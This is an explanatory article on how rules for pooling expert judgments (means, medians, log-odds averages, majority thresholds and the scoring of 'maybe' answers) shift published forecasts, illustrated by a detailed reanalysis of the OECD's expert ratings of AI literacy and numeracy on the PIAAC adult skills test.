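# How aggregation rules change expert forecasts of AI capabilities and risks

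## How many expert answers become one number

An aggregation rule is the complete procedure for turning a panel's answers into one figure. Governments, research institutes and survey teams need such a rule whenever they ask experts what artificial intelligence (AI) can do, when it will do more, or how dangerous it could become. Experts on AI disagree widely. If one panellist puts the chance of an event at 1% and another at 90%, the published figure depends heavily on the rule. Two analysts can therefore publish very different results from the same answers without either making an arithmetic error.

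Combining judgments is much older than AI. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported in *Nature* on about 800 visitors to an English agricultural fair who had guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess, meaning the one in the middle when all the guesses stand in order, was 1,207 pounds. The ox weighed 1,198, and the average visitor missed by far more. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, start from Galton's ox and define an aggregation rule as a function: a list of individual judgments goes in, one per person, and a single collective judgment comes out. Published forecasts about AI take a longer route, because analysts also make choices before and after the function does its work. The usual steps are these:

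1. Collect the answers. Analysts choose the panel, word the question and decide whether the experts talk to each other first.
2. Code them. "Very unlikely" becomes 5%, say, or "yes" becomes 1.
3. Keep or drop the uncertain answers: "maybe", "don't know", a skipped question, or any other reply that takes no side.
4. Weight the experts. Either everyone counts the same (equal weighting) or some count for more.
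5. Pool the numbers with a formula.
6. Apply a cut-off, if someone wants a yes or a no.
7. Report. Someone picks the headline and decides how much of the disagreement to show.

A study that seems to skip a step has usually made the default choice there. The early steps also affect the result more than they appear to. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) follows a procedure in which each expert estimates alone, the group discusses its disagreements, and each expert estimates again. The organisers use the group's median to prepare the discussion, so the first answers are pooled before the experts give their final ones. Coding can affect the result just as much. In a large survey of AI researchers, analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's few answers and then combined the curves. The respondents never saw these curves, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should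 we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

### One panel, seven figures

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that AI will cause a certain kind of accident within ten years. They answer 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 90%.

| What the analyst computes | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 31% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 18% |
| Median | 10% |
| Share of experts at "at least 10%" | 60% |
| Share of experts at "more than 10%" | 40% |
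| Median of the lowest three answers | 5% |
| Median of the highest three answers | 50% |

Most experts on this panel put the chance at 10% or more, and most also put it at 10% or less, because the third expert answered exactly 10% and counts towards both majorities. The last two rows come from subpanels, which are parts of the panel that analysts treat separately. Here one subpanel contains the more sceptical experts and the other the more concerned ones, and the 10% expert is in both.

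Weighting also changes the result. Counting the 90% expert twice raises the mean to 41%, while counting the 1% expert twice lowers it to 26%. The Kent Clark Center, which polls economists, publishes both raw votes and votes weighted by each economist's stated confidence from 1 to 10, according to the Clark Center Forum's *Methodology*.

### The three pooling formulas

Write p₁, p₂, … pₙ for the probabilities that n experts give.

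The mean of probabilities, also called the linear opinion pool, is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n. For the five experts, the mean is (1 + 5 + 10 + 50 + 90) / 5, or 31.2%.

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size. With an even number of experts there are two middle answers, and analysts usually take the point halfway between them.

The geometric mean of odds method converts each probability p into odds, o = p / (1 − p), so 10% becomes 1/9 and 90% becomes 9. It then multiplies the n experts' odds together, takes the n-th root, and converts the result back into a probability, p = o / (1 + o). The five experts' odds are 1/99, 1/19, 1/9, 1 and 9. Their product is 1/1881, and its fifth root is about 0.22, which gives a probability of 0.22 / 1.22, or about 18%.

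*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the last rule as an ordinary average of the logarithms of the odds. The mean and the geometric mean are therefore both ordinary averages, taken on different scales, and the gap between 31% and 18% comes entirely from the scale. Averages in general have this weakness, though some changes of scale are harmless. Dietrich and List give the example of temperature, where averaging in Celsius and then converting to Fahrenheit gives the same answer as converting first. They contrast it with a quantity that people could measure on either a linear or a logarithmic scale, where the average has no meaning apart from the scale. The median depends only on the order of the answers, so it stays at 10% on any scale that preserves that order. It can also be interpreted as the result of a vote, because with an odd number of experts it is the only value that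 a majority considers not too high and a majority considers not too low.

### Shared evidence and extreme answers

The right formula for a panel depends on how the experts arrived at their numbers. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out the conditions under which each formula gives exactly the right probability. The mean is right when each answer describes a different case and only one case applies. For example, if someone asks a question about "Cambridge", the probability that the answer is yes might be 30% if they mean the English city and 80% if they mean the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the overall probability is 55%. The equivalent belief about an expert panel is that one expert has the right model of the world and nobody knows which.

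The geometric mean of odds suits experts who have all seen the same evidence and differ only in how they interpret it. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, defend it for that case because it is externally Bayesian, meaning that when everyone learns a new fact, the group's forecast is the same whether the experts update before or after their forecasts are pooled. The arithmetic mean lacks this property, so someone could shift the group's forecast by choosing when to release the fact.

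All three formulas fail when the experts hold separate private evidence. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, then each sees independent evidence and moves to 80%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 80%, but the combined evidence justifies 94%, which the analyst finds by multiplying the odds (4 × 4 = 16 to 1) without taking a root. Real AI panels probably fall between fully shared and fully separate evidence, since members read much of the same public research but some also know things the others do not. An analyst cannot work out the overlap from five percentages alone.

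The formulas differ more when an answer is extreme. Suppose the most sceptical expert says 0.01% instead of 1%. The median does not change and the mean falls only from 31.2% to 31.0%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 18% to 8%. If that expert says 0%, the geometric mean of odds is zero, whatever the other four answers are. Adamczewski had this problem with the survey of AI researchers. For nearly every year, many respondents' curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1, and the rule broke down. An analyst can set a floor and raise any lower answer to it, but the result depends on the floor. For the panel with the 0% answer, floors of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% give 18%, 12% and 8%, which is why Adamczewski considers the fix too subjective for a headline result. A panel with one answer of 0% and another of 100% has no geometric mean of odds. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a comparison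 of ways to combine AI systems' forecasts, uses 50% in that case by convention.

People disagree about whether it is good that an average of log-odds is so sensitive to extreme answers. Defenders say that an expert who answers 0.1% instead of 1% may well know something, and that a mean of probabilities almost ignores the difference. Averaging each with a second answer of 10% gives 5.05% and 5.5%. An online essay, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, argues that a single unreliable source can move an average of log-odds by any amount, whereas one expert among five can move a mean of probabilities by at most 20 percentage points. That limit offers less protection when the true chance is tiny. One commenter on the essay imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who says one in ten, which gives a mean of about one in 100.

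The same essay raises a stronger objection, about consistency. Suppose three experts consider outcomes A, B and C, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The mean assigns a third to each outcome. The geometric mean of odds assigns about 32.5% to each, for a total of about 97%, and the median assigns 25% to each, for a total of 75%. Analysts can rescale the figures to add up to 100%, but then the published chance of A depends on whether anyone also asked about B and C.

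### When an expert does not know

Now add a sixth expert, who answers "don't know". An analyst has at least three options.

Dropping the "don't know" answer leaves every figure unchanged, but it assumes the sixth expert would have answered much like the rest. Scoring it as 50% raises the mean to 34%, the geometric mean of odds to 22%, and the share of the panel answering "at least 10%" to 67%. The median rises to 30%, halfway between the two middle answers of 10% and 50%. It would have stayed at 10% if the analyst had used the lower of the two instead. Scoring "don't know" as 50% is also odd for a rare event, because a 50% forecast of such an event would be alarming.

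The third option applies to vote shares. The analyst keeps the sixth expert in the denominator without counting the reply as agreement. The share at "at least 10%" then drops from three out of five (60%) to three out of six (50%), which is no longer a majority, although nobody has changed their mind. The Clark Center Forum uses two of these conventions. It keeps economists who do not answer in the denominator of its raw charts and drops them from its confidence-weighted ones.

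The effect of a missing answer also depends on the pooling formula. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an AI forecaster that runs several times on each question and scores any failed run as 50%. If four runs give 95% and a fifth fails, the failure lowers the pooled forecast by about nine percentage points when the formula averages probabilities, but by only about four when it averages log-odds.

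### Scoring a forecast after the event

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of fifty events and ten of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at 20%. If twenty-five happen, those forecasts were far too low. The Brier score of a single forecast is (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

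Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. For example, when the two experts who each moved from 50% to 80% both say 80%, the event happens 94% of the time, so their average of 80% is too close to 50%. A common correction is "extremising", which multiplies the average log-odds by a factor above 1 to push the pooled forecast away from 50%. With a factor of 1.5, the five-expert panel's 18% becomes 9%.

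Here is how the panel would score under each formula.

| Pooled forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, 31% | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Geometric mean of odds, 18% | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Median, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Average of the five experts' own scores | 0.59 | 0.21 |

A short proof shows that when experts disagree, their mean forecast always scores better than the average of their individual scores, whether or not the event happens. The geometric mean of odds has no such guarantee, and in this example it scores worse than the experts' average if the event happens. Which formula ranks higher depends on the outcome, so one event is not enough to tell which is better. Over many questions with this same spread of answers, the mean would score better than the median if more than about 21% of the events happened.

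### Judging a rule by its logic or its record

One way to defend an aggregation rule is to show that it has a property that a fair or rational procedure ought to have. Dietrich and List's 2014 paper divides these defences into procedural ones (the figure should represent the panel fairly) and epistemic ones (it should track the truth), and concludes that the mean has a good procedural defence but no epistemic one. Analysts may therefore be right to choose one rule to report what a profession thinks and another to produce the best available forecast.

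The other defence is the track record, where the mean tends to come last. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested several rules on the forecasts of more than 1,300 people about 69 mostly geopolitical questions. An extremised average of log-odds scored best, and the plain geometric mean of odds beat both the median and the mean. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared only the mean and the median, using the first thirty forecasts for each question in a series of tournaments, and the median generally won. These results don't establish a universal ranking. Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*, concluded that no single process is best in all circumstances, and volunteers forecasting elections and wars may share evidence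 quite differently from a panel of AI researchers.

Track records are mostly missing for distant forecasts about AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Nobody can yet compute a Brier score for a forecast about 2060, for example. Some analysts instead use experts' records on short-run questions. They either weight experts by their results on seed questions, whose answers the analysts know or soon will, or recruit superforecasters, people who forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. Both approaches assume that skill on questions that resolve within a year carries over to questions that resolve in decades.

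## Scoring "maybe" and "don't know": the OECD literacy ratings

In 2021 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on policy, asked eleven computer scientists whether AI could pass a reading test written for adults. It scored their answers under several aggregation rules and published the results side by side in 2023. The rules gave nearly the same overall score, but their scores for the hardest questions differed widely.

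The test was the literacy part of the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC). About 250,000 people aged 16 to 65 took the survey in its first cycle, between 2011 and 2018. A typical question presents a job posting, a web page or a newspaper article and asks for information from it. The OECD sorts the 57 questions by how hard adults find them. Seven are at Level 1 or below, where the reader usually has to find one fact in a short text. Fifteen are at Level 2 and 23 at Level 3. The other twelve, at Level 4 and above, involve long texts, inference and plausible wrong answers.

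According to the OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, the experts rated how confident they were that AI could answer each question, using a scale from 0% (a firm No) to 100% (a firm Yes) in steps of 25 points. A rating of 50% meant "Maybe", and experts could also answer "Don't know". They were asked to imagine a research team with one year and $1 million to adapt existing techniques to the test, building one system for all the literacy questions.

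The experts had two weeks to answer online. Ten days later they met for a four-hour video discussion, and each received a sheet beforehand with their own ratings next to the group average. They could then revise their answers, but nobody did, so the published figures rest entirely on first answers. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who later reviewed the OECD's methods, write that experts in these studies often said during the meetings how they would change their ratings but never went back to the survey. In this case the survey had 113 questions, including the numeracy part.

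These ratings are now out of date. The experts often had GPT-3 in mind, an early OpenAI language model, and they answered about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Text understanding in GPT-4 versus humans* reports that GPT-4, a later model, did considerably better than high school and university students on difficult passages from admission tests. The OECD has since given GPT models tasks from its school test for 15-year-olds, as *Putting AI to the test* describes, so it no longer depends on experts to guess the result.

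### Three ways to count the same answers

The OECD decided by vote whether AI could answer each question. The analysts marked a question solvable if more than half of the votes were yes and unsolvable if more than half were no. They dropped any question without a majority. AI's score was the share of the remaining questions marked solvable.

The analysts then tried three definitions of a vote:

- **Yes/no rule.** Ratings of 75% and 100% count as Yes, and ratings of 0% and 25% count as No. The analysts drop every Maybe.
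- **Weighted rule.** A rating of 75% counts as three-quarters of a Yes and a rating of 25% as three-quarters of a No. Ratings of 0% and 100% count in full. The analysts again drop every Maybe.
- **Half-Yes rule.** The weights stay the same, but each Maybe counts as half a Yes.

None of the three rules counts "don't know" for either side. The OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* reports scores of 80%, 81% and 83%. The OECD also published the number of questions with a verdict under each rule. Only one whole number of solvable questions fits each percentage, so the rest of this table can be calculated from those figures.

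| Rule | Questions with a verdict | Solvable | Published score | Solvable as a share of all 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 54 | 43 | 80% | 75% |
| Weighted | 53 | 43 | 81% | 75% |
| Half-Yes | 54 | 45 | 83% | 79% |

Weighting raised the score from 80% to 81% without adding a single solvable question. It removed one question from the denominator instead.

Weighting can remove a majority. Suppose seven experts take a side on a question. Two answer 100%, two answer 75% and three answer 0%. Under the yes/no rule, Yes wins by four votes to three. Under the weighted rule, Yes gets 1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 3.5 out of 7, which is exactly half and so not a majority, and No gets 3. The analysts drop the question as undecided, although more experts lean towards Yes than towards No.

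The denominator of 7 in this example, the number of voters, is an inference. It is based on the numeracy part of the study, where weighting cut the number of questions with a majority from 53 to 42. Dividing by the number of voters fits that drop much better than dividing by the total weight of the votes, because with total weight a question could lose its simple majority only through an exact tie, and weighting would rarely have had much effect. In this example the total weight is 6.5, and dividing by it would have given Yes a majority of 54%.

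If that is right, weighting can remove a verdict but never reverse it. A narrow majority must have marked the dropped question unsolvable, because the number of solvable questions stayed at 43. AI's score rose because some of the experts who voted No were not certain.

### Half a Yes, but never half a No

Under the half-Yes rule, a Maybe can count toward Yes but never toward No. Compared with the weighted rule, this can move a question from unsolvable to undecided, or from undecided to solvable, but not the other way. Each of those moves raises AI's score, so the half-Yes rule can only increase the score or leave it unchanged, whatever the experts meant by Maybe.

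Suppose three experts answer 100%, four answer 0% and four answer Maybe. Without the Maybes, No wins by four to three. If each Maybe counts as half a Yes, Yes wins by five to four, so AI no longer fails the question. If each Maybe counted as half a Yes and half a No, No would still win, by six to five. Splitting the Maybes evenly never changes the result of a simple majority vote, so the OECD's score would have stayed at 81%.

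Whether AI passes the question in this example or leaves it undecided depends on the denominator. The OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021* describes it as all ratings, including the Maybes. If each Maybe adds a full vote to the total, Yes has 5 out of 11, or 45%, and the question is undecided. But counting each Maybe as half a Yes and a full vote in the total pulls the Yes share towards 50%, so including the Maybes should have reduced the number of questions with a two-thirds majority. The published number instead rose from 30 to 42. Each Maybe therefore probably added only half a vote to the total, in which case AI passes here with 5 out of 9, or 56%. Taken literally, this version of the rule would mark a question as solvable even if all eleven experts had answered Maybe.

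The OECD adopted the half-Yes rule because some experts used Maybe to mean an uncertain Yes. Others may well have used it to mean an uncertain No, which the rule does not account for.

The headline figure changed by only two percentage points, even though 20% of all the literacy answers were Maybe or "Don't know". The OECD dropped most of these answers before it measured agreement. It reports that 78% of experts, on average, agreed with the group's verdict on a literacy question, which it calls high consensus, but this figure covers only the experts who took a side. With a fifth of the answers uncertain, the average majority was roughly 62% of the whole panel, or about seven experts out of eleven.

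### A stricter majority and a higher score

A simple majority can be narrow, so the OECD also tried a two-thirds majority. This stricter threshold raised AI's score on the hardest questions, though one would expect it to lower the score. The OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* reports that, under the yes/no rule, AI could answer 70% of the questions at Level 4 and above with a simple majority and 86% with a two-thirds majority.

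This happened because the stricter threshold applied to both verdicts. A question needed two-thirds of the votes to count as solvable, but it also needed two-thirds of the votes to count as unsolvable. Most of the No verdicts on the hardest questions were too narrow to survive. The percentages and the number of usable questions are enough to reconstruct what happened to all twelve:

| Questions at Level 4 and above | Simple majority | Two-thirds majority |
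|---|---|---|
| Solvable | 7 | 6 |
| Unsolvable | 3 | 1 |
| Undecided | 2 | 5 |
| Score if analysts drop undecided questions | 70% | 86% |
| Score if undecided questions count as failures | 58% | 50% |
| Score if undecided questions count as successes | 75% | 92% |

The higher threshold removed one success and two failures, so the success rate rose. If undecided questions count as failures, the same change lowers the score from 58% to 50%.

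The OECD calls the 86% the "conservative" measure, but it is conservative only in that it uses questions with more agreement. A reader who wants strong evidence before accepting that AI can do something would require two-thirds for Yes and treat everything else as unproven, which gives 50%. The OECD warns readers to treat the gap between 70% and 86% with caution, because the percentages rest on only ten and seven questions respectively.

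Across the whole test, the two-thirds threshold cut the number of usable questions from 54 to 48 under the yes/no rule. Under the weighted rule, it left 30, including only two of the twelve hardest. This combination can drop a question for lack of agreement even when almost every expert thinks AI can probably answer it. For example, if eight experts take a side, and seven answer 75% and one answers 0%, the Yes side has 5.25 out of 8, or 66%, just short of two-thirds.

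Dropping undecided questions also makes the test slightly easier. Under a simple majority with the yes/no rule, three questions were undecided, one at Level 3, two at Level 4 or above, and none at the easier levels. Counting them as failures lowers AI's overall score from 80% (43 out of 54) to 75% (43 out of 57), while counting them as successes raises it to 81% (46 out of 57). The published 80% is close to the top of that range.

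### Dropping the most doubtful questions

In a separate check, the OECD removed every question with three or more "Maybe" or "Don't know" answers and recalculated the score under the yes/no rule. The overall results stayed roughly the same, but AI's score on the harder questions fell.

This check removed 23 of the 57 questions (40%), because 13 had three uncertain answers and 10 had four or more. Only 11 questions had none. At Level 4 and above, the check removed seven of the twelve questions, leaving at most five for calculating a percentage. Uncertain answers made up 8% of answers to the easiest questions and between 20% and 23% at the other levels.

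Removing the doubtful questions lowers the score at the harder levels, so those questions must have had a higher share of Yes verdicts than the ones that stayed. AI therefore got some of its credit at those levels from questions on which many experts had declined to take a side. When four of eleven experts are uncertain, four Yes votes beat three No votes, so about a third of the panel can decide the result.

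The agreement filter keeps questions on which the experts who voted agreed with each other, and the certainty filter keeps questions on which most experts voted. Both seem like ways to select reliable questions. The agreement filter raised AI's score on the hardest questions, while the certainty filter lowered it on the harder part of the test. These results cover too few questions to show much about which filter is better.

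### The panel mattered more than the scoring

The OECD also calculated a score for each expert by averaging that expert's ratings. When it rounded 25% down to 0% and 75% up to 100% and dropped every Maybe, the scores ranged from 46% for the most pessimistic expert to 100% for the most optimistic. Using the original ratings narrowed the range to 49–95%, and including each Maybe as 50% narrowed it further to 49–89%. Rounding raised the top of the range because it turned optimists' 75% ratings into 100%.

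The gap of 54 percentage points between experts is far larger than the three-point gap between the OECD's scoring rules, and it matters more for the comparison with people. The OECD estimates that an average adult would answer 50% of the literacy questions correctly, compared with 67% for adults at Level 3 and 86% for adults at Level 4. The scores of 80%, 81% and 83%, and the recalculated 75%, all fall between Level 3 and Level 4. Using only the most pessimistic expert's answers would have put AI slightly below the average adult, and using only the most optimistic expert's answers would have put it above adults at Level 4.

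The OECD's policy conclusions depended on AI being above Level 3. The OECD calculated that 59% of workers use literacy skills every day at work and are at or below that level, so AI could affect their reading tasks. None of the scoring rules would have changed this conclusion, though a different panel might have.

The OECD's analysts provided a partial test of that possibility by recalculating the 2021 result using only the six of the eleven experts who had also taken part in its 2016 pilot study. AI's score rose from 80% to 85%, a larger change than any of the scoring rules produced. The two most pessimistic and two most optimistic experts were all newcomers, and leaving out these extremes on both sides changed the majority verdicts.

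Using a vote also hides how confident the experts were. If all eleven had answered 75% to all 57 questions, AI would have scored 100% under each of the three rules, because every question would have had a unanimous Yes, but the average rating would have been 75%. The published 80% is therefore the share of questions that most experts thought AI could answer, not the score they expected AI to get. The 2016 pilot used average ratings instead. The OECD also averaged the 2021 ratings and got similar results. It defended the majority rule as easier to interpret but conceded that the rule ignores minority opinions.

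### What an expert means by "maybe"

An expert who answers Maybe could know the relevant techniques well and judge that AI has about an even chance of success. In that case, it is fair to score the answer as half a Yes and half a No, and dropping it loses information.

A Maybe could also express doubt about the question. The OECD acknowledges that some experts may have had trouble working out what a question required of a machine. Such a Maybe carries no information about AI's abilities, so it makes sense to reword the question and ask again, or to leave it out. Where experts used Maybe as a weak Yes, their answers belong with the 75% ratings, so counting each one as half a Yes gives them too little weight.

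"Don't know" should be easier to interpret than "Maybe", because it should mean that the expert lacks the knowledge to judge. Baret and colleagues note that a specialist in language processing might not know about recent progress in computer vision, and some literacy questions included charts. It is best to ignore such answers and rely on the experts who do know. But the OECD's tables of uncertain answers combine "Don't know" with "Maybe", so they don't show how much of the 20% was ignorance and how much was doubt about AI.

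No single rule can be right for all of these meanings, and the OECD's rules treated every Maybe alike. The OECD also asked the experts to explain each answer, and asked uncertain experts whether AI could do part of the task. These responses might have shown which meaning each expert intended. Analysts could have read the explanations and coded each Maybe accordingly. This would have been slow and would have introduced the analysts' own judgement, but there were only about 125 uncertain answers.

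The other ratings are also ambiguous. A rating of 75% could mean that the expert is fairly sure AI can answer the question, or that a system would get this sort of question right three times out of four. The OECD chose a scale that combined the experts' view of AI with their confidence in that view. Baret and colleagues report that the specialists the OECD consulted in March 2021 approved of this choice.

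Some of the deepest disagreement among the experts did not show up as uncertainty in their ratings. Although the instructions asked for one system that could handle the whole literacy test, some experts judged each question as a separate problem and tended to give higher ratings. They thought "shallow" processing, such as finding the passage whose wording best matched the question, would often be enough. Others imagined a system that could handle any similar test, which they thought needed "deep" processing of meaning, and they rated AI lower. Vasile Rus, the only returning expert whose literacy ratings fell between 2016 and 2021, explained that he had pictured a more general system the second time and had not become more negative about the technology.

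For example, one Level 2 question contained a short financial article and two bar charts ranking ten countries, and asked for two countries whose values fell within a given range. A reader needed only one of the charts to answer it. The experts agreed that reading charts was still hard for AI, but they split evenly on whether AI could answer the question. The optimists argued that a team could train a system on enough similar charts within the budget. The pessimists replied that no general system for questions with graphs and images existed, and that building one would take breakthroughs costing well over $1 million.

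They disagreed about money in the same way. The more optimistic experts thought a budget above $10 million would be enough to master the literacy test, while the pessimists said the budget was not the real obstacle. But most of the panel agreed that systems trained on enough similar examples could solve most questions one at a time, and that no AI in 2021 could handle the whole test as well as a strong human reader.

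## A panel split in two: the OECD numeracy ratings

The OECD's 2021 survey also covered numeracy, where the experts disagreed far more than they had about reading. PIAAC's 56 numeracy questions test everyday maths, such as working out a percentage, reading a graph or counting the objects in a picture. The OECD pooled the ratings of fifteen computer scientists, including four specialists in mathematical reasoning who joined after the original eleven. AI scored 66% under the yes/no rule, 67% under the weighted rule and 73% under the half-Yes rule. These scores were almost as stable as the literacy ones, even though five of the fifteen experts gave AI average ratings between 0% and 20% and another group gave it 80% to 100%.

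### The same score from fewer questions

As with literacy, the published percentages and the number of questions with a verdict are enough to work out how many questions AI passed.

| Rule | Solvable | Unsolvable | Undecided | Published score | Solvable as a share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 35 | 18 | 3 | 66% | 62.5% |
| Weighted | 28 | 14 | 14 | 67% | 50% |
| Half-Yes | 35 | 13 | 8 | 73% | 62.5% |

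Weighting removed seven of AI's successes and four of its failures. The score barely changed because the remaining questions had a similar ratio of successes to failures. The half-Yes rule and the yes/no rule counted the same number of questions as solvable, but the half-Yes rule counted five fewer failures, which raised AI's score by seven points.

Weighting removed only one verdict in literacy but eleven in numeracy, because so many of the numeracy majorities were narrow. One or two ratings of 75% or 25% can be enough to remove the verdict when the majority is narrow.

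The experts did not reach a two-thirds majority on most of the numeracy questions. They reached one on 18 questions under the yes/no rule, eight under the half-Yes rule and three under the weighted rule. The average majority was 62% of the experts who took a side, compared with 78% in literacy. Since 12% of the answers were "Maybe" or "Don't know", that comes to about eight people out of fifteen.

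Uncertain answers were rarer in numeracy than in literacy, where they made up 20%, but the experts disagreed more. Dropping the ten most doubtful questions changed little, so uncertainty was not the main problem.

### Who counts as an optimist

The OECD gives different sizes for the two camps in three chapters. The methodology chapter lists four pessimists and four optimists among the original eleven experts, the results chapter lists five pessimists and four optimists among the fifteen, and the policy chapter lists five of each.

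The individual averages suggest yet another count of the optimists, six. A chart in the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) ranks all fifteen experts by average, and the text gives exact figures for six of them. Jerry Hobbs, a computational linguist, averaged 95% under the yes/no rule, and five people rank above him, so six experts averaged 95% or more.

The mismatch probably comes from how the ratings were coded. The yes/no rule turns each 75% into 100%, so the same person can be an extreme optimist under that rule but fall outside the 80–100% group when the original ratings are used.

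The size of each camp determines how much power the experts in the middle have. Suppose every expert votes Yes or No and each camp votes as a block. With five pessimists and four optimists, AI passes a question if at least four of the other six experts vote Yes. With five pessimists and six optimists, it passes if at least two of the other four do. In both cases, the few experts in the middle decide most of the verdicts.

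The published averages also show roughly what different subpanels would have reported on their own under the yes/no rule:

| Panel | AI's numeracy score |
|---|---|
| The five most pessimistic experts | 5% or less |
| All fifteen experts | 66% |
| The six experts who had also rated AI in 2016 | about 86% |
| The six most optimistic experts | 96% or more |

The first and last rows are limits that assume every expert took a side on every question. Three of the five pessimists averaged 2% or less, so each of them said Yes to at most one question. A majority of the five needs three Yes votes, and at least one must come from those three people, so at most three of the 56 questions could pass. The six optimists cast at most ten No votes in total. A question needs four No votes to fail, so at most two could fail. The third row combines the scores the OECD published for each level of difficulty.

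At most one of the fifteen experts can have had an average between 60% and 94%, so the headline score of 66% describes at most one expert's opinion.

### Two different imagined machines

As in literacy, the experts were largely rating different things. Those who pictured a narrow system for each question gave higher ratings than those who pictured one general system. The split was wider for numeracy because its questions use so many formats, including maps, tables, diagrams and photographs.

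One question showed the logbook of a travelling salesperson and asked what the employer owed for the last trip. The answer is the number of miles times the rate per mile, plus a fixed daily allowance. Experts who gave high ratings argued that developers could train an existing question-answering system on enough similar tables. Experts who gave low ratings accepted that this might work for the logbook, but doubted that one system could answer every question in the test.

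In the group discussion, the experts described three ways to build a system for the whole test. An optimist proposed a set of specialised programs, with a classifier to send each type of question to the right one. An expert in the middle of the range preferred to combine separately engineered components for language, images, analogies and problem solving. Some experts who gave low ratings favoured one model that learned many kinds of task from text and images together, and they rated AI low because that technique was still immature in 2021.

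According to the OECD's policy chapter, both camps seemed to accept that a collection of narrow systems could solve the test and that general mathematical ability was still out of reach. The pooled 66% therefore mixes answers to two different questions, and it depends on how many panellists read the instructions each way. Two separate scores, a high one for narrow systems and a low one for a general system, would have kept this information.

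Some questions also tested skills other than maths. In the 2016 pilot study, the experts gave AI their lowest rating on a question that asked people to count packaged bottles in a picture. Adults found it easy, and a machine would have found the counting easy too, but the packaging hid many of the bottles from computer vision. Problems of this kind may help explain why AI scored lower on the easiest questions in 2021 (67%) than on the next level up (75%).

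### What clearer instructions changed

The original eleven experts' ratings were as far apart after the group discussion as before it, so the OECD held a second workshop with some of them to rewrite the instructions. The new instructions explained what PIAAC measures, gave nine sample questions, and replaced the $1 million budget with the budget of a major commercial AI project. The OECD also asked each expert to describe one system for the whole test before rating it.

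In September 2022, four specialists in mathematical reasoning rated the numeracy questions under these instructions. One gave very low ratings, one gave mostly high ones, and the other two gave ratings in between.

The four specialists said that the instructions were clear, and they weren't confused about how general the system should be. This time they disagreed about timing. The instructions still allowed for some preparation, and the field was moving quickly. Google had just developed Minerva, a language model trained for quantitative problems. The specialists' ratings ran from one end of the scale to the other, although their forecasts were nearly the same. The three with middle or high ratings thought that a development team would succeed in less than a year. The fourth rated existing techniques, which could not yet pass, but agreed that AI would probably pass within a year.

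The OECD compared the specialists' pooled scores with those of the original eleven experts and found them similar. The original panel's score was 12 percentage points higher at Level 2 and somewhat lower at the other levels. The OECD concluded that neither the new instructions nor the specialists' expertise had much effect on the group result. Four specialists are weak evidence for this. With one expert at each extreme, the two in the middle decided nearly every verdict, so the similarity could easily be a coincidence.

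The OECD then pooled the ratings of all fifteen experts, although the two groups had worked from different instructions and the specialists had rated AI about nine months after the others. Baret and colleagues report that agreement on numeracy did not improve between 2016 and the later rounds, and that the project still could not get adequate agreement in the numerical ratings after several changes of method.

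### Why AI seemed to get worse at maths

*Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (Elliott, 2017) describes a 2016 pilot in which eleven computer scientists rated AI's ability to answer questions on the same tests. They met for two days and chose Yes, No or Maybe for each question. Elliott combined their ratings in several ways. His main measure averaged the experts' ratings for each question, then averaged those results across questions. He concluded that 62% of workers used literacy, numeracy or computer problem-solving skills every day at a level that computers were close to reproducing, and that only 13% used them daily at a higher level.

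To compare the two studies, the OECD recalculated the 2016 results with its newer majority rule. AI's numeracy score fell from 80% in 2016 to 66% in 2021, and from 75% to 40% on the hardest questions. The OECD called this decline implausible, and it is hard to see how it could be real, since researchers in 2021 could still use every technique that existed in 2016.

Other panels and rules give the opposite result:

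| Panel and rule | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All experts, majority rule | 80% | 66% |
| Six returning experts, majority rule | about 59% | about 86% |
| Six returning experts, mean of their averages | 58% | 67% |
| The same, without Vasile Rus | 56% | 80% |

Changes in who took part and in what people thought they were rating explain much of this. The five experts who left after 2016 had each rated AI above 50% on average, while four of the nine who joined were among the five lowest raters in 2021. Rus went from 70% to 2% because he pictured a much more general system the second time, as he had in literacy. Four of the other five returning experts raised their ratings, and the fifth, Hobbs, went from 98% to 95%.

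The majority rule then magnified the change. If eight of fifteen experts say AI can answer every question at some level, AI scores 100%. If one of the eight switches sides, the score falls to 0%, while the mean moves only from 53% to 47%. The OECD found a smaller decline on the harder questions when it used averages, and acknowledged that one vote usually decided those questions.

The OECD also points out a weakness of the mean. When half the panel says 0% and the other half says 100%, the mean is 50%, which a reader will take for middling ability even though nobody on the panel believes that. Neither rule shows that the panel was split, so analysts have to publish that separately.

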